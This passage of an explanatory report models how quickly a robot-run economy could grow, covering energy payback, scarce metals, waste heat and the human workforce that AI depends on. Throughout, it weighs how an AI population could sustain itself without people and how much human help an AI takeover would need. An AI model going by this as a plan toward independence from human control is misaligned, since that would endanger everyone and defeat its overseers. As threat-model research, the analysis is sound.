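Office buildings, both owned and rented, account for the largest saving. He also leaves out shops, payroll, human resources and most other services for managing staff. Factories still need their buildings, but not bathrooms, locker rooms or car parks, and lorries and diggers don't need cabs for drivers. He cuts the cost of such structures and vehicles by 10%, which he calls a rough estimate. Law and accounting are harder to divide into needed and unneeded work, because an automated firm would still have to audit its books and decide where to invest.

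These cuts raise the growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88 a year, which shortens the doubling time from about 12 months to nine and a half. The starting figure is higher than 0.59 because it leaves out the extra mining costs and uses a separate estimate of delays for each industry. Binder is more confident about this change than about any other in the third part, and most of it seems hard to dispute. However, his list of what robots need covers only their bodies, computing and electricity, with no separate entry for the charging points and repair workshops that might take up some of the space.

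His other changes are more speculative. He assumes that average factories move closer to the standard of the best ones, that equipment is made cheaper and less durable, and that labour replaces some machinery because it would now be cheap. With all of these changes, the rate reaches 1.28 to 1.41. The higher figure depends on how much cheaper each kind of equipment could be made, and the AI model Claude estimated those limits without any measurements.

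Binder also looks at older American tables and finds that the growth rate with free labour has more than halved since 1947. Most technical progress since then has replaced workers with machinery, so each tonne of steel now requires fewer people but more equipment. If robots made labour cheap, the old methods could become the better choice. When the model can choose from methods used between 1947 and 2017, and most of the other changes are included, the growth rate is 1.69 to 1.84. His overall estimate for the third part is a rate between 1 and 2, or a doubling every four to eight months.

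### How long the change would take

All these rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Machinery makes up 1.1% of American output now and would make up about 17% in Binder's fastest-growing economy. Primary metals would rise from 0.6% to 6.7%. A country that wanted to grow that fast would first have to build up these industries, just as the imaginary economy with too many steel mills would first need more machine factories.

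The second part of the series models this change using 71 broader industries. Each year, a planner decides what to build, while people keep consuming as much as they do now. The machinery and metals industries double within months because they make up so little of today's output. Electricity and other utilities take the longest to double because they are already a large part of the economy and power plants need a lot of equipment.

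At emergency hours and with no construction delays, the output of utilities doubles in 2.4 years. If new equipment takes half a year to come into use and at most half of all output is invested, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3. Reusing existing buildings and machinery would save a few months at most, because much of the country's surplus is housing.

Doubling American electricity generation would add about 490 GW of average output, roughly nine times what all the world's data centres draw now. Nearly all of it would go to industry, since households in the model use no more than before. The model has about 20 million robots by the fourth year, which at 1 kilowatt each would draw only 20 GW, not counting their computing.

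That many robots might not be available in time. Denain and Rivière thought factories could plausibly be making 5 to 10 million humanoids a year three years after demand surged. That would be roughly enough only if the robots lasted several years. The model also assumes that capable robots and automated factories exist from the first day, and that investors fund them at once. On the other hand, an economy close to full automation would probably have already begun to shift towards machinery.

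### Other estimates of robot-driven growth

A year before Binder's series, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) reached a similar result by other methods in *The Industrial Explosion*, a report for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They describe three stages.

In the first stage, AI systems direct human workers. *The Industrial Explosion* estimates that this could bring a one-time, roughly tenfold increase in physical output. Workers would become about twice as productive, since the best manual workers already produce perhaps two to six times as much as the average one. Better-run firms would roughly triple output again, and the rest would come from more people doing physical work.

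In the second stage, robots replace those workers and build more robots and factories. The report estimates that, with present technology, the number of robots could double about once a year. In the third stage, tiny machines assemble products from the molecular scale up and might copy themselves within days or weeks.

Only the second stage is close to what Binder calculates. The first stage would not make AI self-sufficient, however much it raised output, because people would still be doing the physical work. It might still matter a great deal, since robots would then start with more machinery and power plants.

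Forethought also allows for improvements in robots. The investment bank Goldman Sachs estimated that their cost had recently fallen by 40% a year, more than the 15% to 20% it had forecast. At those rates, the number of robots a given sum buys doubles every one and a half to four years. Binder keeps technology fixed, so he would expect the time in practice to be shorter than his 1.2 years. The two results support each other somewhat, but they aren't fully independent, because Davidson commented on Binder's work before publication.

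In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that factories can usually produce their own value in new equipment within a few weeks to a few months, so the economy might double every month or so if machines could replace nearly all factory workers. That is a growth rate of about 8 a year, six times Binder's theoretical maximum for free labour. The estimates probably differ because Binder's tables also include the mines, power plants, roads and buildings that factories depend on, which take much longer to produce their own value.

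In their review of the theory, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production, so that machines can copy themselves, would dramatically raise the growth rate in a wide range of models. Automating research would speed up this increase but might not cause it alone. Their review supports Binder's starting point, that growth could accelerate sharply without any new inventions, but it doesn't establish whether the doubling time would be one year or five.

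### Metals and fuels

Mined metal stays in use, so doubling the amount of machinery means mining about as much metal as people have mined in all of history. Miners take the richest deposits first, and ore with half the metal content requires roughly twice the equipment and energy per tonne of metal.

Copper is the most serious case among the metals industry uses in bulk. The average ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and about 0.5% now. Binder estimates that the next deposits would contain 0.37% by the time the economy had doubled, and about 0.15% by the time it was ten times as large. Below about 0.1%, copper atoms are locked inside ordinary rock instead of forming separate mineral grains, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

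| Metal | Mining equipment per tonne if the economy doubles | If it grows fivefold | If it grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 1.0 × today's | 1.2 × | 1.4 × |
| Aluminium | 1.0 × | 1.2 × | 1.4 × |
| Copper | 1.4 × | 2.0 × | 3.3 × |
| Nickel | 1.5 × | 2.5 × | 4.0 × |
| Dysprosium (for strong magnets) | 1.7 × | 4.0 × | 7.0 × |

Binder replies that this would hardly slow growth. Mining is such a small part of the economy that realistic increases for all metals would take only about 0.02 off the yearly growth rate. Industry could also use substitutes. An aluminium cable that carries the same current as a copper one is thicker but weighs about half as much. Rare-earth magnets are harder to replace, because robots' motors need strong magnets and the kind made without rare earths is only about a tenth as strong. But miners could extract enough dysprosium by digging up far more of the other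 rare earths than anyone wanted and discarding the surplus.

His answer about metals seems sound for the first few doublings. But a tenfold increase takes 3.3 doublings, or about four years at his fastest steady rate, so an industry that kept growing would reach the difficult deposits quite soon.

Oil would run short sooner. People have already extracted about half of the recoverable oil, and Binder estimates that the rest would be enough to build an economy twice today's size but not five times. Gas would last until the economy was roughly eight to ten times today's size. Coal could support much more growth than that, but burning it would be disastrous for the climate.

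Switching to other power sources slows growth more than running short of metals does. At emergency hours, and without counting construction delays, an economy running on nuclear power at the prices expected in 2030 would grow at 0.50 a year, doubling every 1.4 years. With solar panels and four hours of battery storage, it would grow at 0.45 a year at 2030 prices (doubling every 1.5 years) and 0.37 at 2023 prices (every 1.9 years). Four hours of storage isn't enough to last the night, as Binder accepts, so a reliable solar supply would cost more.

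These rates are well below the 0.70 he uses for more expensive mining and fuel when calculating his main result. His figure of 1.2 years therefore fits an economy that still burns a lot of fossil fuel better than one that has stopped using it. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* considers whether better energy technology could make up the difference.

### Chips hidden in broad categories

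Readers of the series have objected that advanced chips might hold back everything else. The tables have one entry for semiconductors, which combines the most advanced processors with much simpler devices. Their data are also from 2017, before any company used extreme ultraviolet lithography in mass production. The equipment figures are coarser still, covering only about 70 broad industries, and Binder gives each detailed industry the average for its group. The model therefore assumes that a chip fab needs only as much equipment per dollar of output as the average electronics factory, which is almost certainly too little.

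Binder answered that chips are too small a part of the total for this to matter much. If a fab takes a long time to build, a steadily growing economy can start more of them earlier. He said he hadn't studied the question in detail, and that one of the larger categories could hide a shortage.

The rapid growth in sales of AI computing power partly supports his reply. But much of that growth came from better designs and from using a larger share of the industry's capacity for AI, and neither can continue forever. Starting fabs earlier also helps only when the economy is already growing steadily. During the first few years, ASML and its suppliers would have to expand from their present size.

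The model also can't show how small a self-sufficient industry could be. Its rules are the same at any size, so in the model an economy a thousandth as large would grow just as fast. A real industry would need at least one whole lithography machine, however few chips it made.

### Tasks that machines can't do

Jones and Tonetti (2026) expect automation to accelerate growth far more gradually. In their model, American output is only 4% higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher in 2060.

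The reason is what Jones and Tonetti call "weak links". Many tasks are of little use without the others. If making a car takes 20 tasks and machines do 19 of them almost instantly, the factory can still make cars only as fast as people do the twentieth. Looking at past automation, Jones and Tonetti find that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers at the tasks they do. The economy as a whole gains much less, because the tasks people still do hold it back.

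Binder replies that people whose jobs disappear could do the remaining tasks. If humans were still needed for one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers, and by then AI systems would probably have learned the remaining tasks. If production doubled every 1.2 years, growing 20-fold would take a little over five years. Some of the remaining tasks might require years of training, as repairing fab equipment does, so retraining millions of people could take much of that time.

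His reply is reasonable for an economy with people in it, but it doesn't apply to AI systems that have to run industry alone. If everyone died and machines still couldn't do one in 20 essential tasks, nobody would be left to do them, and production would stop once stocks ran out.

Binder's analysis doesn't directly contradict Jones and Tonetti's, because they start from different assumptions. Jones and Tonetti base their forecast on how automation has progressed in the past, while Binder asks what would happen once machines could do all the work needed to make more machines. Binder says that forecasting slow growth amounts to predicting that full automation won't happen, and that this may be right. The person who shared Forethought's interview with him on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that his analyses show fast growth is possible but indicate very little about how likely it is.

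### Who would buy the output

Companies normally build factories because they expect customers. If the economy doubled every year, people might soon have as many cars and houses as they wanted, and companies would then have no reason to build more.

Binder calculates that giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. He also expects companies and countries to keep investing to avoid falling behind their rivals. An economy that reinvested only half its output would still double every 20 months.

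Unmet wants would therefore support a little over three doublings. Beyond that, growth would depend on new products or on competition, including military competition, and governments might agree to limit it. Binder doubts that such limits would last, because any country that allowed the robots would soon be much richer than its neighbours.

An AI population without people would build machines only for its own upkeep and growth, so it wouldn't need customers. Demand for its output would depend on how large it was trying to become.

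## How quickly an energy supply can pay for its own construction

A growing industry needs more power plants, and building them uses energy from the plants it already has. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates how quickly an energy supply could produce enough energy to build a copy of itself. Today's solar panels take about a year. He thinks a system of thin, disposable panels could do it in about ten days, although nobody has built one.

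### Payback time as a limit on growth

Binder's example is a solar panel that takes 100 megajoules (MJ) to make and produces 10 MJ a day. (One kilowatt-hour is 3.6 MJ.) Its energy payback time is ten days. If all its output goes into making more panels, the fastest possible growth rate is:

maximum growth rate = 1 ÷ energy payback time

The maximum growth rate here is 0.1 a day. New panels start supplying energy as soon as robots install them, so the number of panels could double in 6.9 days, slightly less than the payback time. The number could not double faster even if labour, materials and factories cost nothing. Actual growth would be slower, because an economy also uses energy for other things.

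Another common measure is energy return on investment (EROI), which is the energy a source delivers over its life divided by the energy used to build and run it. For solar panels, nearly all of that energy goes into building them, so EROI is roughly the lifetime divided by the payback time. A source with a higher EROI provides more surplus energy over its life, but how fast the supply can grow depends on the payback time. Panels with a payback time of one year and a lifetime of 25 years have an EROI of 25, and a fleet of them could double in about eight months. Panels with a payback time of ten days and a lifetime of 30 days have an EROI of 3, but their fleet could double in about a week.

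### How much surplus a society needs

The share of energy left over for other uses is 1 − 1/EROI, which is 50% at an EROI of 2, 88% at 8, and 95% at 20. Murphy therefore argues in *The Energy Return on Investment threshold* that the exact EROI matters little once it is well above 8.

Hall, Balogh and Murphy (2009), in *What is the Minimum EROI that a Sustainable Society Must Have?*, counted the energy needed to refine oil, transport it, and maintain the lorries that use it and the roads they drive on. They concluded that oil needs an EROI of about 3 at the well to be useful for transport. A later diagram by Lambert, Hall and others, shown in Energy Skeptic's *How much net energy return required to prevent collapse?*, raises the minimum to 5 to also grow food, 7 or 8 to support workers' families, 9 or 10 for education, 12 for health care and 14 for the arts. The diagram marks the higher values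 as increasingly speculative.

Lambert, Hall and colleagues also compared countries in *Energy, EROI and quality of life*, and found no further improvement in living standards above an EROI of 20 or an energy supply of 150 gigajoules per person. If the 150 gigajoules is a yearly figure, it averages about 4,750 watts, twice what the average person uses now.

An AI population would have no families, schools or hospitals to support, so by the diagram's figures the minimum EROI would fall from as much as 14 to about 3. But servers and robots would replace the people, and they could use less energy than the people did or several times more, depending on how much computing they need.

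The minimum return also depends on what counts as energy invested. If that includes everything the AI population needs for its upkeep, including robots and chip fabs, any return above 1 is enough to survive. Solar panels already return at least 20 times the energy used to make them, though this narrower measure leaves out the rest of that upkeep. A lack of surplus energy therefore seems unlikely to stop self-sufficient AI, but a long payback time could slow its growth.

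### Energy in Binder's model of the economy

Binder uses his input-output tables to calculate a payback time for every industry, including energy. This is how long an industry's equipment must run to make as much of its own product as was used to build that equipment, including what suppliers used. For a steel mill, it is the time needed to replace the steel that went into the mill and into making its machines.

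| Industry | Payback with today's energy supply | Payback in an all-electric economy on solar power |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Electric power generation | 30 days | 1.6 years |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Machine shops | 19 days | 19 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Material-handling equipment | 17 days | 17 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |
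| **Whole economy's maximum growth rate** | 1.15 a year (doubling in 7 months) | 0.48 a year (doubling in 17 months) |

These figures assume that robots do all the work at emergency hours and that nobody maintains offices or car parks for human staff. The 1.15 is higher than the 0.88 he reached for a similar economy in the third part, probably because it leaves out construction delays.

With today's energy supply, the two energy industries have the longest payback times in the list, though electric power's is only a day longer than that of machine tools. Neither industry alone comes close to limiting the economy's growth to its actual maximum. A payback time of 41 days would allow growth of 9 a year, eight times that maximum, which is lower because the economy needs many kinds of equipment at once. The 30 days for electric power is too low, because it counts only the electricity used to build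 power plants, and much of the energy used to make their steel and concrete comes directly from fuel.

In the all-electric economy, power generation becomes the main limit on growth. Its payback time of 1.6 years would hold growth to 0.64 a year even if nothing else slowed it, and the economy as a whole grows at 0.48 a year.

If supplying energy took no resources, today's maximum growth rate would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, and the doubling time would fall from seven months to five and a half. Machine tools and steel would then limit growth. Better energy technology would therefore do little to speed up an economy that burns fossil fuels, but it could roughly triple the growth rate of one that runs on solar power.

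### Published payback times for solar, wind and nuclear

Recent measurements put the energy payback time of solar systems at about a year. Fraunhofer ISE's *Photovoltaics Report* (2025) gives 0.9 years for European-made systems in southern Europe and 1.1 years in northern Europe. The 2026 edition (Philipps and Warmuth) also gives about one year. *Environmental life cycle assessment of electricity from PV systems* (Frischknecht, 2022) gives 1.2 years for ordinary silicon panels on a European roof and 0.9 years for cadmium telluride panels. A later update of this work assumes that panels last 30 years and inverters 15 (pv magazine, *IEA-PVPS releases fact sheet on environmental life cycle assessment of PV Systems*, 2024). None of these systems includes batteries.

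These figures are lower than Binder's 1.6 years, but they count energy differently. The published method counts a panel's electricity as the fuel a power plant would have burned to generate it. Fraunhofer ISE's historical comparison assumes that plants turn 35% of their fuel's energy into electricity, so each kilowatt-hour from a panel counts as nearly three kilowatt-hours of fuel. This can give panels shorter payback times where power plants are less efficient. pv Europe reports payback times from 0.44 years in India to 1.42 years in Canada, and differences in sunshine explain only part of that gap.

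In an all-electric economy, there is no fuel to save. Suppose that two thirds of the primary energy used to make a panel goes into generating electricity for the factories, and the rest is fuel burned for heat. The electricity doesn't change the comparison, because the conversion applies equally to the panel's output. But the panel now has to replace the heat with electricity, one unit for one:

payback time = 2/3 × 1 year + 1/3 × (1 year ÷ 0.35) = 1.6 years

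The two-thirds share is only a guess, but the sum shows that Binder's figure is compatible with the published ones.

Wind turbines typically pay back in six months to a year. Estimates for nuclear plants range from a few months to several years, mainly because researchers disagree about how much energy goes into building the plant and preparing its fuel. Nuclear plants also take years to build, and this slows growth just as construction delays do in Binder's model of the whole economy. If an industry spends the energy on average L years before the plant starts, the limit becomes:

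growth rate × payback time × e^(growth rate × L) = 1

A plant that generates as much energy in half a year as its construction used would allow a growth rate of 2 per year if it started producing immediately. If it takes three years to start (L = 3), the limit falls to 0.48 per year, which is no higher than in Binder's all-solar economy.

Ordinary progress in solar panels won't shorten their energy payback time to days. Fraunhofer ISE found that payback time has fallen by 12.8% each time the total number of panels ever made has doubled. At that rate, going from one year to ten days would take 26 more doublings, which means making nearly 70 million times as many panels as the world has made so far. Even doubling every three to six months, as Lackner and Wendt proposed for their desert machines, would require panels that take much less energy to make than today's.

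### A solar power system that lasts one year

Chemistry limits how much energy manufacturers can save on each kilogram of material. Turning ore into metal takes a minimum amount of energy whatever the method, and the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice that minimum. Binder therefore saves energy by using less material. He points out that most of the weight of today's panels is there to make them last for decades. According to Fraunhofer ISE, an ordinary panel weighs 11.6 kilograms per square metre, two thirds of it glass. Binder's panel weighs 0.1 kilograms per square metre and has to last only one year.

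The panel is a sheet of plastic film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick. Robots would unroll it on the ground and pin it down with steel staples. It contains two layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light strongly, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. The upper layer captures visible light and the lower one infrared. Binder assumes that this "tandem" cell turns 25% of sunlight into electricity. In a sunny place, a square metre would generate about 40 watts on average. Making it would take 4.1 MJ, which it would generate in 28 hours.

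Nobody makes such tandem cells on a large scale, and silicon made up about 98% of the panels produced in 2024. Tandem cells of this kind have reached 28% efficiency in the laboratory, but official records can be set with cells as small as one square centimetre. Perovskites also tend to break down in moisture, heat and ultraviolet light, and in this design only very thin coatings and plastic would protect them during a year outdoors.

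Copper cables would carry the current from each hectare of panels to a converter, which would raise the voltage for long-distance transmission. Aluminium lines on steel towers would then carry the power at 500,000 volts. Higher voltages allow thinner lines but need taller towers, and 500,000 volts roughly balances the two.

To supply power at night, Binder chooses iron-air batteries, which turn iron oxide into iron when they charge and let the iron rust when they discharge. They need little energy to make because iron ore takes almost no energy to obtain. However, they return only about 55% of the electricity put into them, compared with 85% to 90% for lithium-ion batteries, so the system needs more solar panels. The catalyst he relies on has worked for only a few hundred hours in tests, and a simpler one would lower the efficiency to 50%.

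The table shows how much energy each part of the system needs per watt delivered on average, if the power has to travel 1,000 kilometres.

| Part of the system | Energy to make it, per watt delivered | Contribution to payback time |
|---|---|---|
| Panels | 0.15 MJ | 1.8 days |
| Cables, converters and transmission lines | 0.57 MJ | 6.6 days |
| Batteries | 0.17 MJ | 2.0 days |
| Total | 0.90 MJ | 10.4 days |

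The distance between the solar panels and the factories affects the energy payback time more than the panels themselves do. The whole system would take 4.3 days to generate the energy used to build it if the factories were next to the panels, and 28 days if they were 3,000 kilometres away.

Binder designed the system with help from Claude and warns against taking the exact numbers too seriously. He argues that the total is fairly reliable because the energy is spread over many components, which seems right. If the panels took ten times as much energy to make as he expects, payback at 1,000 kilometres would rise from ten days to 26. If every part of the system took ten times as much, payback would take about 100 days, still much faster than today's solar panels. The bigger doubt is that a system this flimsy might not work for a year.

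The design would have little benefit for an AI population that was only maintaining its size. Rebuilding it every year would use about 3% of its output, compared with 4% for replacing today's panels if they generate the energy used to make them in one year and last 25 years. Robots would also have to lay the whole solar field again each year.

### Adding factories and delays

The ten days don't include the energy used to build the factories that make the panels, lines and batteries. Normally that energy hardly matters, because it is spread over decades of output. But in an industry that grows by about 10% a day, the average factory is only ten days old and has made very little.

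For example, Binder estimates that an aluminium smelting cell takes 2.6 million MJ to build and turns out metal containing 62 million MJ of embodied energy a year. It must run for 16 days before the energy in its output equals the energy used to build it. A factory that makes power electronics would need 151 days. Adding up 36 such processes, he gets a payback time that rises with the growth rate:

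payback time in days = 10.4 + 154 × growth rate per day

The growth rate can't exceed 1 ÷ payback time, and both conditions hold at a growth rate of 0.054 a day. Payback then takes about 19 days, and the system doubles in 13. Including the time to process materials and build the factories lengthens the doubling time to 16 days. Binder also considers delays of up to 12 days each time materials move between steps, and the doubling time stays under about a month.

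Some of these assumptions are very optimistic. Claude designed the factories to be as light as possible and estimated that most would take two or three weeks to build. Denain and Rivière estimated six to nine months for the fastest Chinese factories. Putting the longer times into Binder's equation gives a doubling time of about five to six weeks. Binder also calculates that with factories as heavy as today's, the system would double in 32 days before construction delays. Adding a six-month construction time would raise that to roughly two months.

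The energy supply could still double within months even if many of Binder's assumptions about factories were wrong, but the rest of the economy would grow more slowly. In his model, an economy with free energy and today's other equipment takes five and a half months to double, so halving the solar system's doubling time from two months to one would make almost no difference to the economy's growth. Binder expects mining and smelting to cause few problems, but accepts that vehicles, robots and chips might slow growth more, and that their limits are harder to estimate from basic physics.

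### Scarce elements

A fast-growing solar industry might also run out of certain elements. Binder compares the amounts his system needs with known reserves, the deposits that miners could profitably work today. The table shows how large the system could grow before it used up the reserves of each element. It starts from 18 terawatts (TW), or 18,000 GW, roughly the rate at which the world now uses energy of all kinds.

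| Element | Size of system that uses all known reserves | Doublings from 18 TW |
|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 60 TW | 1.8 |
| Iodine | 70 TW | 1.9 |
| Tin | 480 TW | 4.7 |
| Nickel | 540 TW | 4.9 |
| Copper | 1,100 TW | 5.9 |

Caesium and iodine, both used in the perovskite, run short first. Binder notes that factories could extract iodine from seawater at a higher cost and that other recipes could probably avoid caesium. Less profitable or less certain deposits would provide more of the other elements.

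He is too optimistic about copper, which he says would become a problem only after panels covered most of the Earth's land. Covering all the land would take about 5,300 million tonnes of copper, while known reserves are 980 million tonnes and all identified resources are 1,500 million. By his own figures, the reserves would run out when panels covered about 18% of the land, and the identified resources at about 28%. Aluminium could replace much of the copper, as it already does in his transmission lines.

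These amounts also cover only one generation of equipment, which lasts a year. Without recycling, a system that stayed at 18 TW would use up the known reserves of caesium in about three years and of iodine in about four. An industry that used disposable panels would have to recover nearly all the iodine and caesium from the old ones.

### Land and waste heat

At 40 watts per square metre, panels producing 18 TW would cover about 450,000 square kilometres, the size of Sweden, before storage and transmission losses. Panels covering all the world's land would produce about 6,000 TW.

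Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate how soon steady growth would reach limits like this. The time depends on the growth rate and on how far away the limit is:

years until the limit = ln(limit ÷ present energy use) ÷ growth rate

Because the time until growth ends depends on the logarithm (ln) of the limit, a much higher limit delays the end only a little. At 15% growth a year, a limit ten times as high would delay it by 15 years.

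The limit they discuss most is waste heat. Nearly all the energy people and machines use ends up as heat, which the Earth can shed only by warming and radiating more into space. If world energy use grew by 15% a year, with the energy coming from fuels or nuclear fusion, the oceans would reach boiling point in about 67 years. Their calculation appears to start from −18 °C, which would be the Earth's temperature without its greenhouse effect. Starting from the actual average of about 15 °C would shorten this by about five years.

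The added heat would harm the climate long before that. By the same physics, about 1,700 TW of it would warm the Earth by 1 °C, and melting ice and extra water vapour would add to the warming. The table applies their formula to their growth rate and to Binder's, starting from their paper's figure of 20 TW for present energy use. The two heat columns assume that the energy doesn't come from sunlight.

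| Growth rate | 1 °C of warming from waste heat | Solar panels cover all land | Oceans reach boiling point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 a year (Nachtrieb and Smith) | 30 years | 38 years | 67 years |
| 0.48 a year (Binder's all-solar economy) | 9 years | 12 years | 21 years |
| 1.15 a year (his economy with today's energy supply) | 4 years | 5 years | 9 years |
| 16 a year (his one-year solar system) | 3 months | 4 months | 8 months |

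The last row is purely hypothetical, since the rest of the economy could not grow that fast.

The 67-year figure is also a poor forecast, because Nachtrieb and Smith take their 15% growth rate from AI's recent electricity use but apply it to all the energy the world uses. They put AI's share of electricity in 2024 at only 1.5%. Growing at 15% a year from there, AI would take about 40 years to match the world's present energy use, so the oceans would boil after a little over a century. Their computer simulation treats AI separately, and solar panels cover the land by about 2100. Because the simulation leaves out the climate, fusion then keeps expanding until its fuel runs out in 2200, decades after their own equations would have boiled the oceans.

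Solar power adds less heat than fusion, because the sunlight would mostly have warmed the ground anyway. But dark panels on bright sand absorb light that the sand would have reflected. If the sand reflects 35% of the light and the panels 10%, each square metre of panel absorbs about 50 extra watts on average, more than the 40 watts of electricity it produces. An industry that covered the deserts with panels would still warm the planet, though it could offset some of this by making other surfaces more reflective.

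Nachtrieb and Smith consider solar collectors in space the obvious next step. Smith works for the rocket company Blue Origin, which would benefit if they were built. By their figures, even the Sun's entire output would allow only about 133 more years of growth at 15% a year.

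## How much human labour AI depends on today, and the power needed to replace it

The fastest growth rates for energy and industry are based on the assumption that robots have replaced every worker. The robots' power use would depend on how many people they replaced, and nobody appears to have counted the people who keep AI running. Cotra guesses that there are tens of millions. At 340 watts of electricity per worker, machines that replaced 30 million people would draw about 10 GW, less than a fifth of what the world's data centres draw now.

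### What Cotra and Lee think AI needs

Lee doesn't dispute Cotra's guess at how many people AI depends on today, though neither offers a calculation. They disagree about how far automation could reduce that number. Cotra asks whether millions of robots could do nearly everything while a few thousand people do the rest. Lee is confident that far more than thousands of people would still be needed, but he doesn't know whether it would be millions or hundreds of millions.

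Arithmetic supports Lee's point. If robots did 99% of the work of 30 million people, the remaining 1% would be 300,000 full-time jobs. To get down to 3,000 jobs, robots would have to do 99.99% of the work. Lee also points out that the leftover work is scattered, so one crew can't do all of it. If 10,000 mines, substations and factories each needed one person on duty around the clock, they would need about 44,000 people in total to cover the shifts.

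Cotra cares about the exact number of people AI systems would need because it affects how much human help an AI takeover would require. A million people would mean getting the cooperation of something like a whole society, but if AI systems needed only a thousand, a small group of coerced or willing helpers might be enough.

### Checking the guess against employment figures

Electricity is the largest of the industries that AI obviously relies on. It employs 22.6 million people in generation, grids and storage, according to IEA figures reported by Power Peak Digest. The IEA counted 76 million energy jobs worldwide in 2024, but that total includes vehicle manufacturing and energy efficiency, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *World Energy Employment 2025*, so many of those workers have little to do with AI.

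Chip-making employs far fewer people. The regional workforces on an undated map from the SEMI Foundation, the training arm of the chip industry's trade association, add up to about 2.2 million. The foundation expects the industry to need 2.6 million workers by 2030. Tom's Hardware's *Semiconductor industry faces critical talent crisis* reports a SEMI projection that companies will have to hire about a million additional skilled workers by then. The two projections are hard to reconcile unless many of the new workers replace people who leave.

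The table adds three rougher figures. The mining figure is a round number for formal mines and quarries, and perhaps twice as many people dig by hand in small informal ones. The data centre figure assumes 0.3 permanent staff per megawatt, as at the large new AI sites, a ratio that is probably too low for older and smaller buildings. The humanoid factory figure comes from Denain and Rivière.

| Industry | Workers worldwide |
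|---|---|
| Electricity | 22.6 million |
| Mining | about 20 million |
| Chip-making | about 2.2 million |
| Data centres (120 GW of capacity) | about 36,000 |
| Humanoid factories, at 10 million robots a year | 40,000 to 120,000 |

Whether these figures support Cotra's guess depends on how much of each industry serves AI. Data centres use about 1.7% of the world's electricity, and 1.7% of electricity workers is about 380,000 people. Adding data-centre staff and all chip workers, including those who make chips for cars and washing machines, gives 2.6 million. To reach 30 million, there would have to be more than ten people upstream, in mines, steelworks, chemical plants and transport, for each of these workers. That ratio is possible but looks high.

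However, a power grid can't run with only 1.7% of its workers. The crew that repairs a substation serves nearby houses as well as the data centre, but AI needs the whole crew. Electricity, mining and chips together employ about 45 million people, so if whole industries count, AI seems to depend on tens of millions of workers.

Machines would probably have to take over the work of between 2.6 million and 45 million people. If everyone died, homes would no longer need electricity, so machines could abandon much of the grid. They could also do without jobs that exist only to serve other workers, such as payroll.

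### The missing map

Cotra says she is "craving" a detailed map of the whole chain of people, machines and power plants that an AI population of millions needs. It would show how many of each are needed, and which tasks people still do by hand at a company like TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most advanced AI chips. She would then track how the number of people needed falls.

Existing studies don't measure all the human labour AI depends on. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, follows the chain from mined minerals through electricity and chips to the finished model, but measures how concentrated each market is, not how many people work in it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, describes the chips, data centres and networks behind AI to study competition between companies. *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, from the Washington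 think tank CSIS, covers workers, but only in the skilled trades that American data centres will need up to 2030. In its high case, apprenticeships would have to expand by at least half.

A complete count of the workers AI depends on would be difficult because the supply chain has no natural end. Each mineral has its own chain, from the mine to the refinery to the finished material. Official statistics also stop at different points. The IEA, for example, counts the people who build and install power plants but not those who make the steel for the plants.

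An input-output table, combined with government figures on employment by industry, could give a first estimate of how much human labour AI depends on. One could trace a year's spending on data centres back to jobs in steel, chemicals and haulage. The result would be better than a guess, though limited by the tables' broad industry categories.

### Whether chip plants could restart without their staff

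Fab workers are not interchangeable, which a headcount doesn't show. Lee guesses that restarting the fabs without their staff might take decades, because the workers have unwritten, or tacit, knowledge of particular machines.

Small gaps in such knowledge matter because so many steps have to go right. Besides its thousand or more steps, making a chip can take as many as 500 specialised chemicals, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), and the loss of one input can stop production far down the line. Suppose that a wafer has to survive 1,000 steps and that each step has the same success rate:

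share of wafers that survive = (success rate per step)^1,000

| Success rate per step | Wafers that survive |
|---|---|
| 99.99% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 37% |
| 99% | 0.004%, or one in 23,000 |

Real fabs can redo some failed steps, so this overstates the losses in practice. But a new team could still get each step almost right and produce almost no working chips.

Companies' behaviour also suggests that the knowledge is hard to acquire. Epoch AI notes that most chip designers send their designs to TSMC instead of trying to replicate its know-how, though the enormous cost of a fab is another reason to do so. TSMC's expansion to Arizona is a more direct test. In 2023 the company delayed its first fab there by about a year, citing a shortage of skilled workers, and brought in experienced technicians from Taiwan. The knowledge did transfer within a few years, but this was a mild test because people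 who already had the knowledge were there to teach it.

Cotra mainly replies that AI companies will have trained their systems on this knowledge long before any test of self-sufficiency. Lee doubts that the incentive to do so is as strong as she thinks. If a fab wouldn't run much faster without people, he argues, the owner would save only some salaries. Cotra answers that the profit would come from building more fabs, because TSMC isn't expanding fast enough for the AI companies. Lee agrees that more fabs would be profitable, but suggests that the difficulty of moving tacit knowledge to America may be what holds them back. If so, that helps Cotra's case, because it gives companies a strong reason to capture that knowledge.

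The reason is weaker for less profitable parts of the chain, and some of the knowledge there may disappear first. The IEA finds that for every young person who starts work, 1.7 workers are close to retirement in nuclear power and 1.4 in grid jobs. Unless somebody records what these older workers know, neither their successors nor an AI system will be able to learn it from them.

Cotra also thinks future AI systems might manage without such records. They could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. This seems plausible for a very capable system, but the chips it runs on would be failing in the meantime. At the failure rate in Meta's Llama 3 run, 41% of the GPUs would still work after ten years and 17% after twenty. At the low end of IBM's rates, 9% would be left after ten years and fewer than 1% after twenty. Each wafer takes about three months to make,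 so a team that had to wait for finished chips before trying again would get only four attempts a year. It could run many variations at once and test short sequences of steps much faster. Still, if restarting took two decades, then without a large stock of spare chips, few AI systems would be left to finish the job.

### AI systems that direct human workers

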